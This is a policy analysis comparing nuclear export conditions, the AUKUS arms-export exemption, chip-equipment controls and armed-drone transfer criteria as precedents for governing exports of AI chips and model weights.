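The partner accepts IAEA safeguards on everything it receives, without time limit, and on all its other peaceful nuclear activities. It promises not to use the imports for explosives or any other military purpose, not to pass on material or secret data without American consent, and to keep nuclear material physically secure. It needs American approval to store plutonium or highly enriched uranium obtained through the trade, and to enrich or reprocess what it has received. Enrichment raises the share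 of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and reprocessing extracts plutonium from used fuel. Either can produce reactor fuel or bomb material. If the partner sets off a nuclear device or ends its safeguards agreement, the United States may demand its exports back. The ninth condition extends the others to anything the partner makes with sensitive American technology.

Almost all of these conditions are promises by the partner. At two other points, U.S. agencies consider evidence of what the partner can do. The State Department must write a Nuclear Proliferation Assessment Statement explaining how the agreement meets the conditions, with a classified annex that it prepares in consultation with the Director of National Intelligence. Later, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses individual exports, must find that the recipient's physical security is adequate.

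A nuclear cooperation agreement does not oblige the supplier to sell. Congress approved the first agreement with China in 1985 but barred licences until the president certified that China would use the items peacefully. It suspended cooperation after the Tiananmen crackdown, and President Clinton signed the certifications only in January 1998.

The president can exempt an agreement from any of the nine conditions, but the agreement then takes effect only if Congress votes to approve it. An agreement that meets all nine conditions takes effect after 90 days of congressional session unless Congress passes a resolution against it. The president can veto that resolution, and opponents then need a two-thirds majority in both chambers to block the agreement.

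### The suppliers' guidelines

The United States is not the only seller, so its conditions would achieve little if other exporters ignored them. India's nuclear test in 1974 showed that a state could misuse technology it had received for peaceful purposes. Seven governments, including the Soviet Union's, began meeting in London the following year. They and others became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose guidelines the IAEA has circulated since 1978 as document INFCIRC/254. The IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026) contains the group's own description of how it works. The guidelines are not legally binding, and each government makes its own decisions on export licences.

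Since 1992 the main condition for exporting reactors and fuel to states without nuclear weapons has been safeguards on all of the recipient's nuclear activities. In 2005 the Nuclear Suppliers Group added an institutional criterion, which is whether the recipient has effective export controls. This criterion is mildly worded, since under the 2016 revision of the guidelines, in the IAEA's *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016), suppliers "should consider restraint" where a recipient's weak export controls create a risk of forbidden re-export.

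The strictest criteria cover enrichment and reprocessing technology. They date from 2011, when the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New Nuclear Suppliers Group guidelines for the export of sensitive technologies* (2011) reported the change. In the 2016 revision they are as follows:

| What the recipient must have | What it concerns | What the supplier relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Membership of the NPT and full compliance with it | Promise | Treaty status and past conduct |
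| No unresolved IAEA finding of a serious safeguards breach | Inspection | IAEA reports and board decisions |
| Adherence to the group's guidelines, and effective export controls | Institution | The recipient's own report to the UN Security Council |
| An agreement with the supplier on non-explosive use, permanent safeguards and retransfer | Promise | Government assurance |
| Agreed standards of physical protection | Promise about an institution | Government assurance |
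| IAEA safety standards and the main safety conventions | Promise about an institution | Commitment and treaty status |
| Comprehensive safeguards and an Additional Protocol in force or, until then, suitable arrangements with the IAEA | Inspection | IAEA access |
| For enrichment, security arrangements at least equal to the supplier's own | Institution | The supplier's own judgement |

Only the condition in the last row requires the supplier to assess the recipient's institutions for itself. For export controls, the guidelines accept a government's statement about its own controls. Inspection carries more weight because an outside body does it and can report a failure without the recipient's agreement.

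The Additional Protocol matters because ordinary safeguards largely cover only the sites and activities that a state declares. Inspections under those safeguards missed North Korea's weapons programme and the Iraqi sites discovered after the Gulf War. The protocol, which governments finalised in 1997, lets inspectors visit places with no nuclear material, such as centrifuge workshops, take environmental samples over wide areas, and seek access to undeclared sites. Kerr and Nikitin report that 146 protocols were in force by September 2026. Of the countries with active Section 123 agreements, only Argentina and Brazil had not signed one, and they run their own joint accounting system.

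Suppliers of enrichment plants should also seek a binding commitment from the recipient not to enrich uranium above 20 per cent, and should design the plant to prevent this as far as practicable. For proven technology, they should deliver the equipment on terms that do not let the recipient copy it. Under this arrangement, usually called a "black box", the recipient gets the enriched uranium without learning how to build the machines.

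### A readiness review outside the licence

Neither list requires a supplier to check that the recipient has a competent nuclear regulator. The IAEA examines this through a separate programme for countries planning their first nuclear power station. Its *Milestones Approach* divides the work into three phases, each ending in a milestone. A country should be ready to make an informed commitment after considering nuclear power, to invite bids after preparing to contract for a plant, and to operate the plant after building it. Getting from the initial idea to an operating reactor takes about 10 to 15 years.

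In every phase, the country has specific tasks under nineteen infrastructure issues. An IAEA official told Nuclear Engineering International that seventeen of them were "soft" issues, such as energy planning, the legal framework and institution-building. Three organisations carry out most of these tasks: a government body that coordinates the programme, an independent regulator that oversees safety, and an owner-operator that must be able to run the plant and satisfy the regulator.

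Since 2009 the IAEA has offered review missions, in which its staff and outside experts assess a country against the nineteen issues. Jordan hosted the first mission. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) later hosted the first review of readiness to operate a nuclear plant. World Nuclear News' *IAEA completes UAE nuclear infrastructure review* reports that the team found seven practices worth copying and some work still to do.

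These missions come closer to assessing governance capacity than anything in Section 123 or the suppliers' criteria, but they are advisory. A team visits only when a government invites it, according to the IAEA's *Integrated Nuclear Infrastructure Review*. World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on Saudi Arabia's nuclear infrastructure* noted that the Saudi government could choose whether to carry out the recommendations from a 2018 mission. Neither an American export licence nor supply under the group's guidelines requires a country to pass a review.

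Nuclear practice is a precedent for AI export controls that refuse supply to a state that will not accept safeguards inspectors, and for helping a state build a regulator over a decade or more. It is a much weaker precedent for refusing supply because the regulator is not yet good enough. Keeping reviews of regulators separate from export licensing may explain why governments accept the reviews so readily. Officials can tell an IAEA team that they have too few trained inspectors without losing a reactor contract, and they would have less reason to be frank if the export licence depended on the team's report.

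### The exception for India

India could not meet the suppliers' central condition. It had tested nuclear devices in 1974 and 1998, had never joined the NPT, and would not put its military facilities under safeguards. In July 2005 India and the United States nevertheless announced plans for civilian nuclear trade. Congress passed a law in 2006 that let the president waive several requirements of the Atomic Energy Act for India. In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group also agreed to an exception for India.

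Under the exception, suppliers may sell listed items to India for civilian facilities under IAEA safeguards. India had undertaken to separate these facilities from its military ones and to sign an Additional Protocol. It had also strengthened its export controls, adhered to the group's guidelines, and said it would continue its testing moratorium and support limits on the spread of enrichment and reprocessing. Under its bilateral agreement with the United States, India also had to build a new national reprocessing facility under safeguards before it could reprocess American-supplied fuel.

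This test was in one respect more searching than the one it replaced, because the suppliers looked at India's steps on export controls and the separation of its facilities, while the ordinary rule would have depended only on its treaty status. But they had no agreed standard for how much was enough, and the process began with an American decision to seek the trade. When they agreed to the exception, India had only promised an Additional Protocol. It later signed one that critics consider weak, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026). The United States, which pressed for the exception, has also had a poor commercial return, as no American company has sold India a reactor since 2008.

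### Enrichment in the UAE and Saudi Arabia

The UAE, which like Saudi Arabia has since negotiated for American AI chips, accepted the strictest terms in any Section 123 agreement. In 2009 it gave up enrichment and reprocessing on its territory and agreed to bring an Additional Protocol into force before the United States licensed any exports. If it broke the ban on enrichment and reprocessing, the United States could end cooperation and require the return of what it had supplied. A State Department spokesman called the agreement "the gold standard". The terms ruled out an enrichment plant rather than testing whether the UAE could manage one responsibly.

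American officials hoped other countries in the region would follow, but by December 2013 the Obama administration had decided not to demand the same of everyone. Vietnam's 2014 agreement had only a statement in its preamble that the country intended to buy its fuel on the international market.

Saudi Arabia refused both terms for more than a decade. Its crown prince said in 2018 that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, Saudi Arabia would follow as soon as possible. Its energy minister said in 2023 that the kingdom planned to develop the entire fuel cycle, including producing low-enriched uranium for its own use and for export. The kingdom has also long said it could turn to China or Russia, as the Cyprus Mail's *US says it reaches nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports.

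The agreement that the United States and Saudi Arabia signed in July 2026 contains neither term. According to an analysis by the Arms Control Association, which opposes the deal, the texts that President Trump sent to Congress in August provide for a two-year joint study of enrichment in Saudi Arabia. If both governments then agree in writing, the kingdom could enrich uranium to 5 per cent, and after a further study to as much as 20 per cent. Press reports describe a possible black-box plant that Americans would build and run.

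In place of the Additional Protocol, the two governments wrote a bilateral safeguards agreement for the IAEA to carry out. Inspectors can visit the sites it covers on 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already there, and take samples. The agreement covers only sites where the two countries cooperate. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) says other future Saudi facilities would fall outside it. The agreement would therefore help detect diversion from an American-supplied plant but would do little to find a secret plant, the problem the Additional Protocol was written to solve.

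The administration says the agreements meet the highest non-proliferation standards. Alexander Bollfrass of the International Institute for Strategic Studies told AP that Washington was willing, at least in theory, to transfer highly sensitive technology without the oversight one would expect (*US and Saudi Arabia sign new nuclear agreement*, 2026).

The government's own assessment statement says that Saudi Arabia "currently lacks comprehensive export control and dual-use regulations". Effective export controls are among the suppliers' criteria for transferring enrichment technology, so in principle the kingdom should not receive it until it closes this gap, but the gap did not prevent the agreement. The favourable IAEA review of 2018 does not contradict the statement's finding, because progress towards running a power station is little evidence of a state's ability to stop re-exports.

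In early December 2026, WPXI's *Trump’s Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces a key Senate vote* reported that the deal would take effect after 14 December unless both chambers of Congress voted to stop it, and that aides doubted there were enough votes to override a veto. *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (Zengerle, 2026) reported that the Democratic sponsors of the resolution to block the deal expected a Senate vote within days. Trump has said that Saudi Arabia must also join the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel, but the agreement contains no such condition.

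The terms that survived differ from those that did not mainly in legal standing. The nine conditions are in statute, and the administration submitted the Saudi agreement as one that meets them all. The ban on enrichment was only a negotiating aim. Congress had tried to strengthen the other term, the Additional Protocol, in a 2020 law that bars the president from submitting the assessment statement for a new partner that lacks one. But the bar lapses 90 days after the president sends Congress a report justifying the agreement, and the administration sent one in November 2025.

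### Unequal access under Article IV

Many states without nuclear weapons regard such conditions as a breach of the bargain they made in the NPT. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination", and commits parties to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Indonesia made the complaint on behalf of the Non-Aligned Movement at the treaty's review conference in May 2026. The movement's *Statement by The Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026) objects to "undue restrictions" by export-control groups that most developing countries do not belong to. It also claims a sovereign right to the full fuel cycle and rejects the use of safety and security measures as a pretext for denying technology.

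The statement also calls for small modular reactors to be introduced without "new benchmarks that could disadvantage developing countries". That objection would apply to almost any test of governance capacity, even one conducted fairly, because poorer states would fail more often.

Goodman (2026), who worked on nuclear policy at the State Department for 30 years, gives the suppliers' reply in *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy*, arguing that Article IV recognises a right to use nuclear energy but not a right to any particular technology. During the negotiations, several countries proposed amendments specifying rights to fuel-cycle technology and duties to supply fuel, but the others did not adopt them. Suppliers also contend that controls make trade possible by giving sellers confidence that nobody will misuse what they sell. Nuclear power has spread from six countries in 1968 to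 more than 30, and the IAEA's annual spending on assistance rose from $2.5 million to $156 million by 2024, about 50% more than inflation and growth in population and membership would explain.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group says that its members have refused listed items to few NPT parties, and that almost all refusals concerned states with unsafeguarded programmes. This is useful evidence about reactors and ordinary equipment, though it comes from the suppliers and leaves out governments that never applied because they expected a refusal. It is less persuasive on enrichment because, according to the Arms Control Association, the United States has never transferred enrichment or reprocessing technology to a state without nuclear weapons, whatever that state's record.

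Because of India's exception, the suppliers cannot say that every country faced the same rule. A government that renounced nuclear weapons in 1968 can fairly ask why one that built them now buys on similar terms, though the suppliers can point to India's undertakings. The Non-Aligned states want a complete ban on nuclear transfers to countries that are outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and have facilities without safeguards.

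### Uranium, chips and weights

Nuclear export rules grade conditions by what the recipient could do with an item, which is a sound principle for AI suppliers too. A reactor that runs on imported fuel leaves its owner dependent on the seller, while enrichment technology can make the owner independent. Hosted access and model weights differ in much the same way. A black-box enrichment plant resembles a hosted model because the customer gets the output while the supplier tries to keep the means of producing it. They also share a risk, since a host government could seize an enrichment plant on its soil, as it could a foreign company's data centre.

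Safeguards work because nuclear material is scarce and measurable. American law uses weight to decide which transfers need a special review of the terrorist threat. The threshold is 2 kilograms for plutonium and 5 kilograms for uranium if its enrichment exceeds 20 per cent. Inspectors can compare such quantities with a state's records, and a theft leaves less material than was recorded. Copying a file of model weights leaves the original in place, so an inspector would find nothing missing. A right to demand the return of exported weights would also achieve little, because the recipient could keep a copy.

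Chips are closer to nuclear equipment, since inspectors can count them and large numbers need buildings and power supplies that are hard to hide. The analogy is weaker for how they are used. A state has to process reactor fuel further to turn it into bomb material, and inspectors may detect this through environmental samples. A data centre can switch from medical research to training a model for cyberattacks without moving any chips, and the hardware looks the same afterwards. A supplier that cares about use therefore needs records of customers and workloads, which the recipient or its data-centre operator keeps.

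Even good monitoring of exported chips would have the same weakness as the Saudi safeguards agreement, because it would cover what the supplier had sold but miss a second data centre full of chips from elsewhere. Governments addressed this problem for nuclear technology by agreeing to an international inspectorate with access to undeclared sites, but only after two secret weapons programmes had come to light. AI has no such inspectorate. It also has no treaty in which recipients have accepted limits in return for a right to the technology, so they are freer than NPT parties to refuse inspection but have a weaker legal claim to be supplied.

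Nuclear suppliers also have more time to assess a recipient. A country spends a decade or more preparing for its first reactor, which is long enough to train a regulator and for outsiders to see whether that regulator can do the job. A buyer of AI chips may want them within months, and the chips would be obsolete before its regulator could complete a similar process of three phases and nineteen issues.

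## The AUKUS exemption: judging another country's export controls

Nuclear suppliers mostly rely on a recipient's own account of its export controls. In December 2023 the US Congress told the president to judge Australia's and the United Kingdom's controls directly, and offered both countries largely licence-free trade in arms if their controls passed. Until then, American weapons, components and technical data had generally needed a State Department licence to reach either country. The offer was part of AUKUS, a security partnership the three governments announced in 2021. Its first part, or "pillar", is meant to give Australia nuclear-powered submarines, and its second covers joint work on other military technology, including AI and hypersonic weapons.

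### The comparable-system test

The condition is in section 1343 of the annual defence law for 2024, which President Biden signed on 22 December 2023. It required a report to Congress on whether Australia, the United Kingdom or both have "implemented a system of export controls comparable to those of the United States", according to the law firm Thompson Hine's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024 Adds Significant Trade Provisions*. Each country also had to give American exporters a comparable exemption from its own controls. Once a country met both conditions, the State Department had to exempt it immediately.

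Since 2000, the Arms Export Control Act had required countries other than Canada to have export controls comparable to America's before receiving this kind of exemption, and had listed what a comparable system should contain. The foreign government has to require American approval before anyone re-exports an American item, obtain binding promises from recipients about end use and resale, keep a watch list of suspect parties, and share trade records with American investigators. Its law should also cover electronic transfers of technology, arms brokering, and penalties for violations. The Defense News opinion article *Is the FY24 NDAA a missed opportunity for AUKUS technology sharing* (2023) criticised Congress for restating the requirement, because this left the outcome to officials who had long been reluctant to relax controls.

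The Australian government introduced the Defence Trade Controls Amendment Bill in November 2023, according to Security & Defence PLuS's *AUKUS Briefing Book Executive Summary Export Control Reforms* (2023), a month before the American condition became law. The resulting Act of 2024 created offences for passing controlled technology to certain foreigners inside Australia, moving controlled items between foreign countries after their export from Australia, and providing certain military services and training to foreigners. It also exempted most transfers to British and American recipients from the permit requirement. A commentator in The Strategist, an Australian policy journal, had asked whether the country could tighten its rules without reproducing the problems of the American system, and whether access to the US market would be worth it. The United Kingdom met the reciprocal condition with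 an open general licence, a standing permission for exports to the other two countries.

The State Department published a draft of the exemption on 1 May 2024, before it had decided whether either country qualified, which suggests that officials expected both to pass. It decided in August that both did. The Commerce Department had already reduced its own licensing requirements for the two countries in April (Friedman, McAllister and colleagues, 2024, *Major Export Controls Revisions and the AUKUS Trilateral Security Partnership*). The State Department issued the exemption as an interim rule on 20 August, and it took effect on 1 September (U.S. Department of State, 2024, *International Traffic in Arms Regulations*).

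Only Australia and the United Kingdom can be assessed for the exemption. Companies asked the State Department to include Canada, which has an older, separate exemption, but the department replied that the law named only those two countries. Congress had therefore chosen them before anyone assessed their institutions.

### Who may use the exemption

The exemption is section 126.7 of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the American rules on weapons exports. The sender and the recipient must each be an American company or person registered with the State Department, a national government department of Australia, Britain or the United States, or an "Authorized User". Authorized Users are mostly British and Australian companies on a State Department list. The eCFR's *Exemptions for defense trade and cooperation*, in its June 2026 text, also requires the transfer to be to or within the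 territory of the three countries. The exemption does not cover items on an excluded technology list, shipments above the value at which Congress must normally receive notice, or the manufacture of significant military equipment abroad.

Even after a favourable finding about the country, a British or Australian company must apply through its own government and sign a set of compliance terms, and both that government and the State Department vet it. One commenter on the draft called the second vetting counterproductive because an allied government had already vetted the company. The State Department kept it, arguing that approval by both governments made the vetting comprehensive. Anyone with access to a weapon or its technical data needs approval, and that often includes the freight forwarder.

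After approval, American officials check much less. Exporters decide for themselves whether a shipment qualifies, and must keep records in case officials ask for them. The recipient no longer has to sign a certificate promising not to resell each sensitive shipment, because Authorized Users make that promise when they enrol.

The rules for dual nationals rely even more on the partners' institutions. An Australian citizen who is also a national of a country barred from receiving American arms can receive classified American items without a further licence. The person must work for an eligible organisation and hold a security clearance equivalent to SECRET or above, which the Australian government can issue.

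This reliance does not extend to exports beyond the three countries. Many companies argued that if the British and Australian systems were comparable, a British or Australian licence should be enough to send an American item on to a fourth country. The State Department refused. In its view, comparable controls mean that each country can prevent illicit transfers from its territory, but whether a government approves an export also depends on its security and foreign-policy interests. The United Kingdom could therefore run its licensing system well and still approve a sale that the United States would reject.

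### Where AI falls on the excluded list

Items on the excluded list still need a licence, whoever the recipient is. They include most missile technology, cluster munitions, the F-22 fighter, nuclear propulsion for ships, classified encryption equipment, and design and manufacturing knowledge for crewed submarines. Some exclusions follow from statute, and others reflect policy judgements that the State Department declined to explain item by item.

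In the 2024 rule, none of the entries for the munitions list's first twenty categories names artificial intelligence or autonomy, so whether an AI system needs a licence depends largely on the equipment it belongs to. Software for an excluded sonar would still need a licence because the sonar does, but software for an ordinary armoured vehicle could move between approved users without one.

Several changes between the draft and the interim rule made autonomous systems easier to share. The State Department removed flight-control and vehicle-management systems for drones from the missile exclusion. The munitions-list entry for these systems covers those that let drones fly as a swarm and, if armed, coordinate their targeting. The department also dropped an exclusion for certain source code after companies said they needed the code to develop and integrate systems together. It dropped another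 exclusion for knowledge of how to manufacture classified uncrewed vessels.

These changes are consistent with Congress's 2023 AUKUS provisions, which require a faster process for transferring AI systems to the two partners and a report every two years on cooperation in AI, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *FY2024 NDAA, Title XIII, Subtitle B* (2023). However, the exemption applies only to items on the munitions list. A general-purpose model not designed for military use falls outside it, and any controls on that model would come from BIS.

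### Use and complaints to 2026

More than 700 British and Australian organisations had become Authorized Users by the end of 2025, according to the State Department's final rule of December 2025. Officials had also reviewed three months of licence requests for the two countries and found that about 18 per cent concerned items excluded from the exemption. The department processed those requests in 16.6 days on average.

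The figure shows that the list excludes a minority of requests, and that those requests move fairly quickly. It does not show that 82 per cent of the trade now needs no licence. The count covers applications, not their value, and some of the other requests may have involved an unapproved recipient or a shipment above the value limit. Companies already using the exemption would also have had no reason to apply, so the sample omits their transfers.

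Companies complained most about the list's length and about having to work with three versions, since Australia and the United Kingdom keep their own. They particularly criticised the submarine exclusions. One company estimated that the three countries would need about 200 manufacturing licence agreements to transfer the knowledge for building submarines, the main purpose of the first pillar. Another argued that exclusions not required by law contradicted the finding that the three systems were comparable. The State Department replied that the most sensitive technologies still needed case-by-case review, and that it would now conduct those reviews faster.

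One commenter described enrolment as slow, burdensome and inconsistent between countries. When another asked whether enrolment involved audits or supply-chain reviews, the State Department answered only that the governments vetted applicants together, without saying how closely anyone examines a company's security before approving it.

The final rule of 30 December 2025 made British and Australian national government departments eligible without appearing on the list. It also added an exemption for moving equipment, already exported under a licence or other approval, to support the three countries' forces on deployment. According to the notes in Counsel Stack's *Control of arms exports and imports*, a law enacted on 18 December had already lifted the requirement to notify Congress of exempt transfers and ordered a review of the excluded list within 180 days and then every year for five years,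 with reasons for each item added or removed. The regulation still contained its value limit in June 2026, although that limit is tied to the notification thresholds.

These revisions all responded to complaints that the exemption was too narrow. The State Department publishes figures on enrolment and processing time, which help in judging whether trade became easier but are little help in judging whether the two countries prevent diversion as well as the finding assumed.

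### Equivalent controls on quantum and chip-making items

In September 2024, BIS introduced worldwide licence requirements for quantum computers, certain chip-making machines and related technology, with an exception based on a simpler test. Under this exception, called Implemented Export Controls, an exporter can send one of these items without a licence to a country that has adopted an equivalent control on it. BIS publishes a table showing which items can go to which countries.

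For AUKUS, officials had to consider a country's whole system for controlling American weapons, while for the licence exception they compare national controls on particular items. A government can therefore qualify for quantum computers before it qualifies for chip-making machines. The item-by-item test is easier to apply to many countries, and it gives each of them a reason to copy a control without waiting for consensus in the Wassenaar Arrangement. But it provides less information about the recipient, because a country can add a machine to its control list in a single regulation even if its customs officers cannot recognise one.

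BIS applied similar pressure in December 2024, when it extended American controls to some chip-making equipment and high-bandwidth memory made in South Korea, even when a Korean company exported them. CSIS notes that South Korea might later receive an exemption if it adopted equivalent controls.

### Legal authority and enforcement

A government that has the right law may be unable or unwilling to use it effectively. CSIS asks separately whether American allies have the legal authority to impose a control, the capacity to enforce it, and the will to do so. It concludes that a lack of legal authority cannot fully explain why allied controls fell short of American ones.

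The Netherlands and Japan are its clearest examples. Both used existing powers to restrict chip-making equipment, in Japan's case under a 1949 law. They announced their plans in March 2023, but Japan's controls did not take effect until July and the Dutch ones until September. Chinese companies stockpiled equipment in the interval. China's imports of this equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same months of 2023, and most came from the Netherlands and Japan. An assessor who checked only the two countries' laws in March would have found that both governments could act but missed the delay.

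A control can also fail after it takes effect. In 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences to export certain chip-making chemicals to South Korea. Japanese companies moved production to their subsidiaries in South Korea, which was legal because Japan had no equivalent of the American rule covering goods made abroad with American technology. This gap in the law became obvious only when companies responded.

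The American system is also an imperfect standard. For years the United States blocked sales of advanced chips to customers openly linked to the Chinese military but allowed sales to other Chinese companies. CSIS judges that this did little to stop shell companies from buying chips for the military. A foreign system comparable to the American one at that time would have had the same gap.

FATF's reviewers grade a country's laws and its results separately, whereas the AUKUS law calls for a single finding that a country has "implemented" a comparable system. That word implies more than passing a statute, but Australia's new offences and the American determination date from the same year, so officials had little enforcement under the new law to examine. Their decades of experience with Australia and the United Kingdom as buyers of American weapons and partners in intelligence probably mattered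 more. A supplier assessing a less familiar state would lack that experience and would need to see inspections, prosecutions and refused sales.

### What comparability leaves out

The comparable-system test mainly measures how well a country prevents diversion. The separate rules on classified material add some evidence of security capacity, since Australian and British users must follow their governments' protective-security standards. None of the conditions covers how the recipient governs the technology's use.

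For instance, an approved British company could receive an American system for coordinating a drone swarm's attacks and supply it to the Ministry of Defence. The company would have to protect the system and would need American permission to send it to most other countries. The British armed forces would not have to show the State Department that they had tested the system in realistic conditions or that commanders could stop an attack. The United Kingdom has its own procedure for the legal review of new weapons, but the exemption does not depend on it.

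Licensing does not guarantee such scrutiny either, but an application lets officials ask about a particular use and attach conditions. The exemption removes that opportunity for items outside the excluded list. Congress accepted this for two close allies whose armed forces it already trusted, but it did not assess how they would use AI.

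## Armed drones and the criteria for arms transfers

Outside the AUKUS exemption, most buyers of American weapons need a licence, and officials are supposed to consider how the recipient will use the weapon before granting one. Governments apply the same licensing rules to weapons containing AI as to other weapons, so these rules are the closest thing now in force to a test of how a recipient governs its use of AI.

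Armed drones offer the longest record of how conditional export rules work for a weapon that depends heavily on software. From 2015, the United States required buyers of its military drones to accept principles on lawful use. China, and later Turkey, sold armed drones on easier terms.

### The Arms Trade Treaty

The United Nations' *Arms Trade Treaty* (2013) covers eight categories of conventional arms, from battle tanks to small arms. It does not mention drones, but states generally treat armed drones as combat aircraft. Article 6 forbids some transfers outright, such as those that would break a UN arms embargo. It also forbids a transfer if the exporting government knows, when it authorizes the transfer, that the recipient would use the weapons for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes.

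Governments rarely have such knowledge in advance, so most decisions fall under Article 7. The exporter must assess whether the recipient could use the weapons to commit serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law, among other harms. It must also consider ways to reduce the risk, such as a joint programme with the importing state, and must refuse if an "overriding risk" remains. Article 11 also requires the exporter to assess the risk of diversion. Possible responses range from asking for more documents to refusing the export.

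Under these articles, a recipient's governance capacity matters only as evidence of risk. The treaty sets no minimum standard for the recipient's institutions and does not define "overriding risk", so two exporters can reach opposite conclusions about the same army. China joined the treaty in 2020 and has the same duty to assess its customers as European exporters. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and announced in 2019 that it would not become a party.

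### The EU's criteria

EU governments license their own arms exports but must judge applications against eight common criteria. The Council of the European Union revised these criteria in *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/779* (2025). Criterion Two, on human rights and the laws of war, requires a government to refuse a licence if there is a clear risk that the recipient might use the equipment for internal repression or serious violations of humanitarian law.

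Criterion Seven, on diversion, requires officials to consider "the technical capability of the recipient country to use and protect" the equipment, and its capability to apply effective export controls. The Council of the European Union's *Council Common Position 2008/944/CFSP* (2008) had mentioned only the technical capability to use the equipment. EU governments later added protection, which brought security capacity into a criterion that already covered diversion control. Criterion Seven is weaker than Criterion Two, however, because officials only have to take these capabilities into account and can still grant a licence for exports to a country with poor export controls.

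The Council of the European Union's *User's Guide to Council Common Position 2008/944/CFSP* (2025), written for licensing officials, treats a recipient's ability to use a weapon as part of assessing diversion risk. If a state orders equipment too advanced for its forces, or spare parts for a system it does not operate, the real customer may be in another country. Officials therefore ask whether the recipient has enough skilled people to operate and maintain the equipment, and whether it looks after similar equipment well. These questions do not test whether an army would use the weapon against protesters.

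The guide's questions about lawful use come under Criterion Two. Officials should look at the recipient's past conduct, its intentions as shown by formal commitments, and its capacity to ensure lawful use. They might ask whether legal advisers trained in the laws of war advise the armed forces, whether officers and ordinary soldiers receive training in them, and whether an independent judiciary can prosecute serious violations. They might also ask whether the unit or agency receiving the weapon can use it lawfully, and whether a sudden change of government could undermine the recipient's willingness or ability to follow the law.

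These questions cover more aspects of governance capacity than American chip rules or the AUKUS test, but the guide is not binding. Governments may interpret it in their own way, and there is no score below which they must refuse a transfer. Much of the information comes from embassies, intelligence services, UN reports and campaign groups. To assess how a recipient manages its weapons stocks, officials can also consult the EU-funded Arms and Ammunition Management Validation System, which covers the recipient's laws, security, staff, training and finances. Inspections after delivery are optional and need the importing state's agreement.

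Under Article 6 of the common position, EU governments must also apply the criteria to listed dual-use items if there are serious grounds for believing that the end user will be a country's armed forces or internal security forces. The EU's dual-use list now includes advanced AI chips. Governments should therefore ask the questions about repression and export controls when those chips are going to a foreign interior ministry's police force, but not when they are going to a commercial data centre, unless there are serious grounds to believe that the police are the real end user.

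### The Leahy law and the Pentagon's directive

American law has a narrower test of conduct in the Leahy law, which Senator Patrick Leahy sponsored in the 1990s. Its two statutes, one for the State Department and one for the Pentagon, prohibit assistance to a unit of a foreign security force if there is credible information that the unit has committed a gross violation of human rights, such as torture or extrajudicial killing. Assistance can resume if the foreign government takes adequate steps to correct the problem, including bringing those responsible to justice.

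Eligibility under the Leahy law depends on the unit's record, so a new unit with no lawyers and little training could pass. The exception gives some weight to institutions, since a government has to investigate and punish its own soldiers to qualify. But the law applies to assistance the United States pays for, and generally not to weapons a government buys with its own money. Wealthy drone customers such as Saudi Arabia and the UAE can therefore largely avoid it.

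The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, also has limited effect on foreign buyers. The January 2023 version requires American systems to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing and, for certain autonomous weapons, approval by senior officials before development and again before fielding. For foreign sales, it refers officials to existing procedures for technology security and the disclosure of military information. Those procedures mainly concern whether the United States can safely release a technology and whether the recipient will protect it. The directive does not require buyers to have a similar system of testing and approval as a condition of sale.

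### Principles of proper use

In February 2015 the Obama administration published a policy for exporting military drones, including armed ones. It routed sales of sensitive systems through government-to-government channels, allowed for monitoring after delivery and required every buyer to agree to four principles. Buyers would follow international law, including humanitarian and human rights law. They would use armed drones only where they had a lawful basis for using force. They would not use drones for unlawful surveillance or unlawful force against their own populations. As appropriate, they would also train operators to reduce the risk of unintended injury or damage.

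American officials could readily check compliance with only the training principle before delivery. The other three were government assurances about future conduct. A buyer did not have to show that it had lawyers to review strikes, or a procedure for investigating a strike that killed the wrong people.

The United States then tried to persuade other governments to adopt similar standards. In October 2016, more than 40 governments joined a declaration on the export and use of armed drones. It affirmed that international law applied to these weapons and that exporters should consider a recipient's record of meeting its obligations under that law. The declaration was not binding, and China and Israel, two of the leading exporters, did not join.

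American officials had few ways to check whether buyers kept their promises. RAND (2024) pointed out that neither the State Department nor the Pentagon had ever trained or assigned staff to monitor how foreign forces used American weapons in operations, although arms transfers were worth $80.9 billion. The Pentagon's end-use monitoring programme sends embassy staff to storage sites to count weapons and check security. Its 2021 report to Congress stated that these visits were "not intended to address a partner nation's operational use of transferred equipment".

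President Biden began to fill this gap in February 2024 with National Security Memorandum 20. It required recipients to give "credible and reliable written assurances" that they would obey international law and not obstruct humanitarian aid. The two departments also had to report on how they judged credibility. RAND described this as a new type of oversight under existing law. The Trump administration rescinded the memorandum a year later, before it had produced much evidence of whether officials could judge such assurances reliably.

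### The missile rule and its reinterpretations

The Missile Technology Control Regime probably had more influence on who could buy large American drones. The G7 countries founded this informal arrangement in 1987 to restrict the spread of missiles able to carry nuclear weapons. Its strictest category covers any unmanned system that can carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, and members are supposed to apply a strong presumption of denial to such exports. The MQ-9 Reaper easily exceeds both limits, so officials reviewed its export under a rule written for ballistic and cruise missiles.

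This presumption depended on payload and range. It applied equally to governments with and without careful targeting procedures, although the United States made exceptions for close allies. It did not apply to smaller drones. Turkey's Bayraktar TB2 carries about 150 kilograms, and China's Wing Loong II was advertised with a weapons load of 480 kilograms, just below the limit. China was not a member of the regime in any case, although it had said it would follow the original guidelines.

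In July 2020 the Trump administration announced that it would treat drones with a maximum speed below 800 kilometres an hour as if they belonged to the less restricted category. The change removed the strong presumption of denial for the Reaper, which is much slower than that, and did not require the other members' consent.

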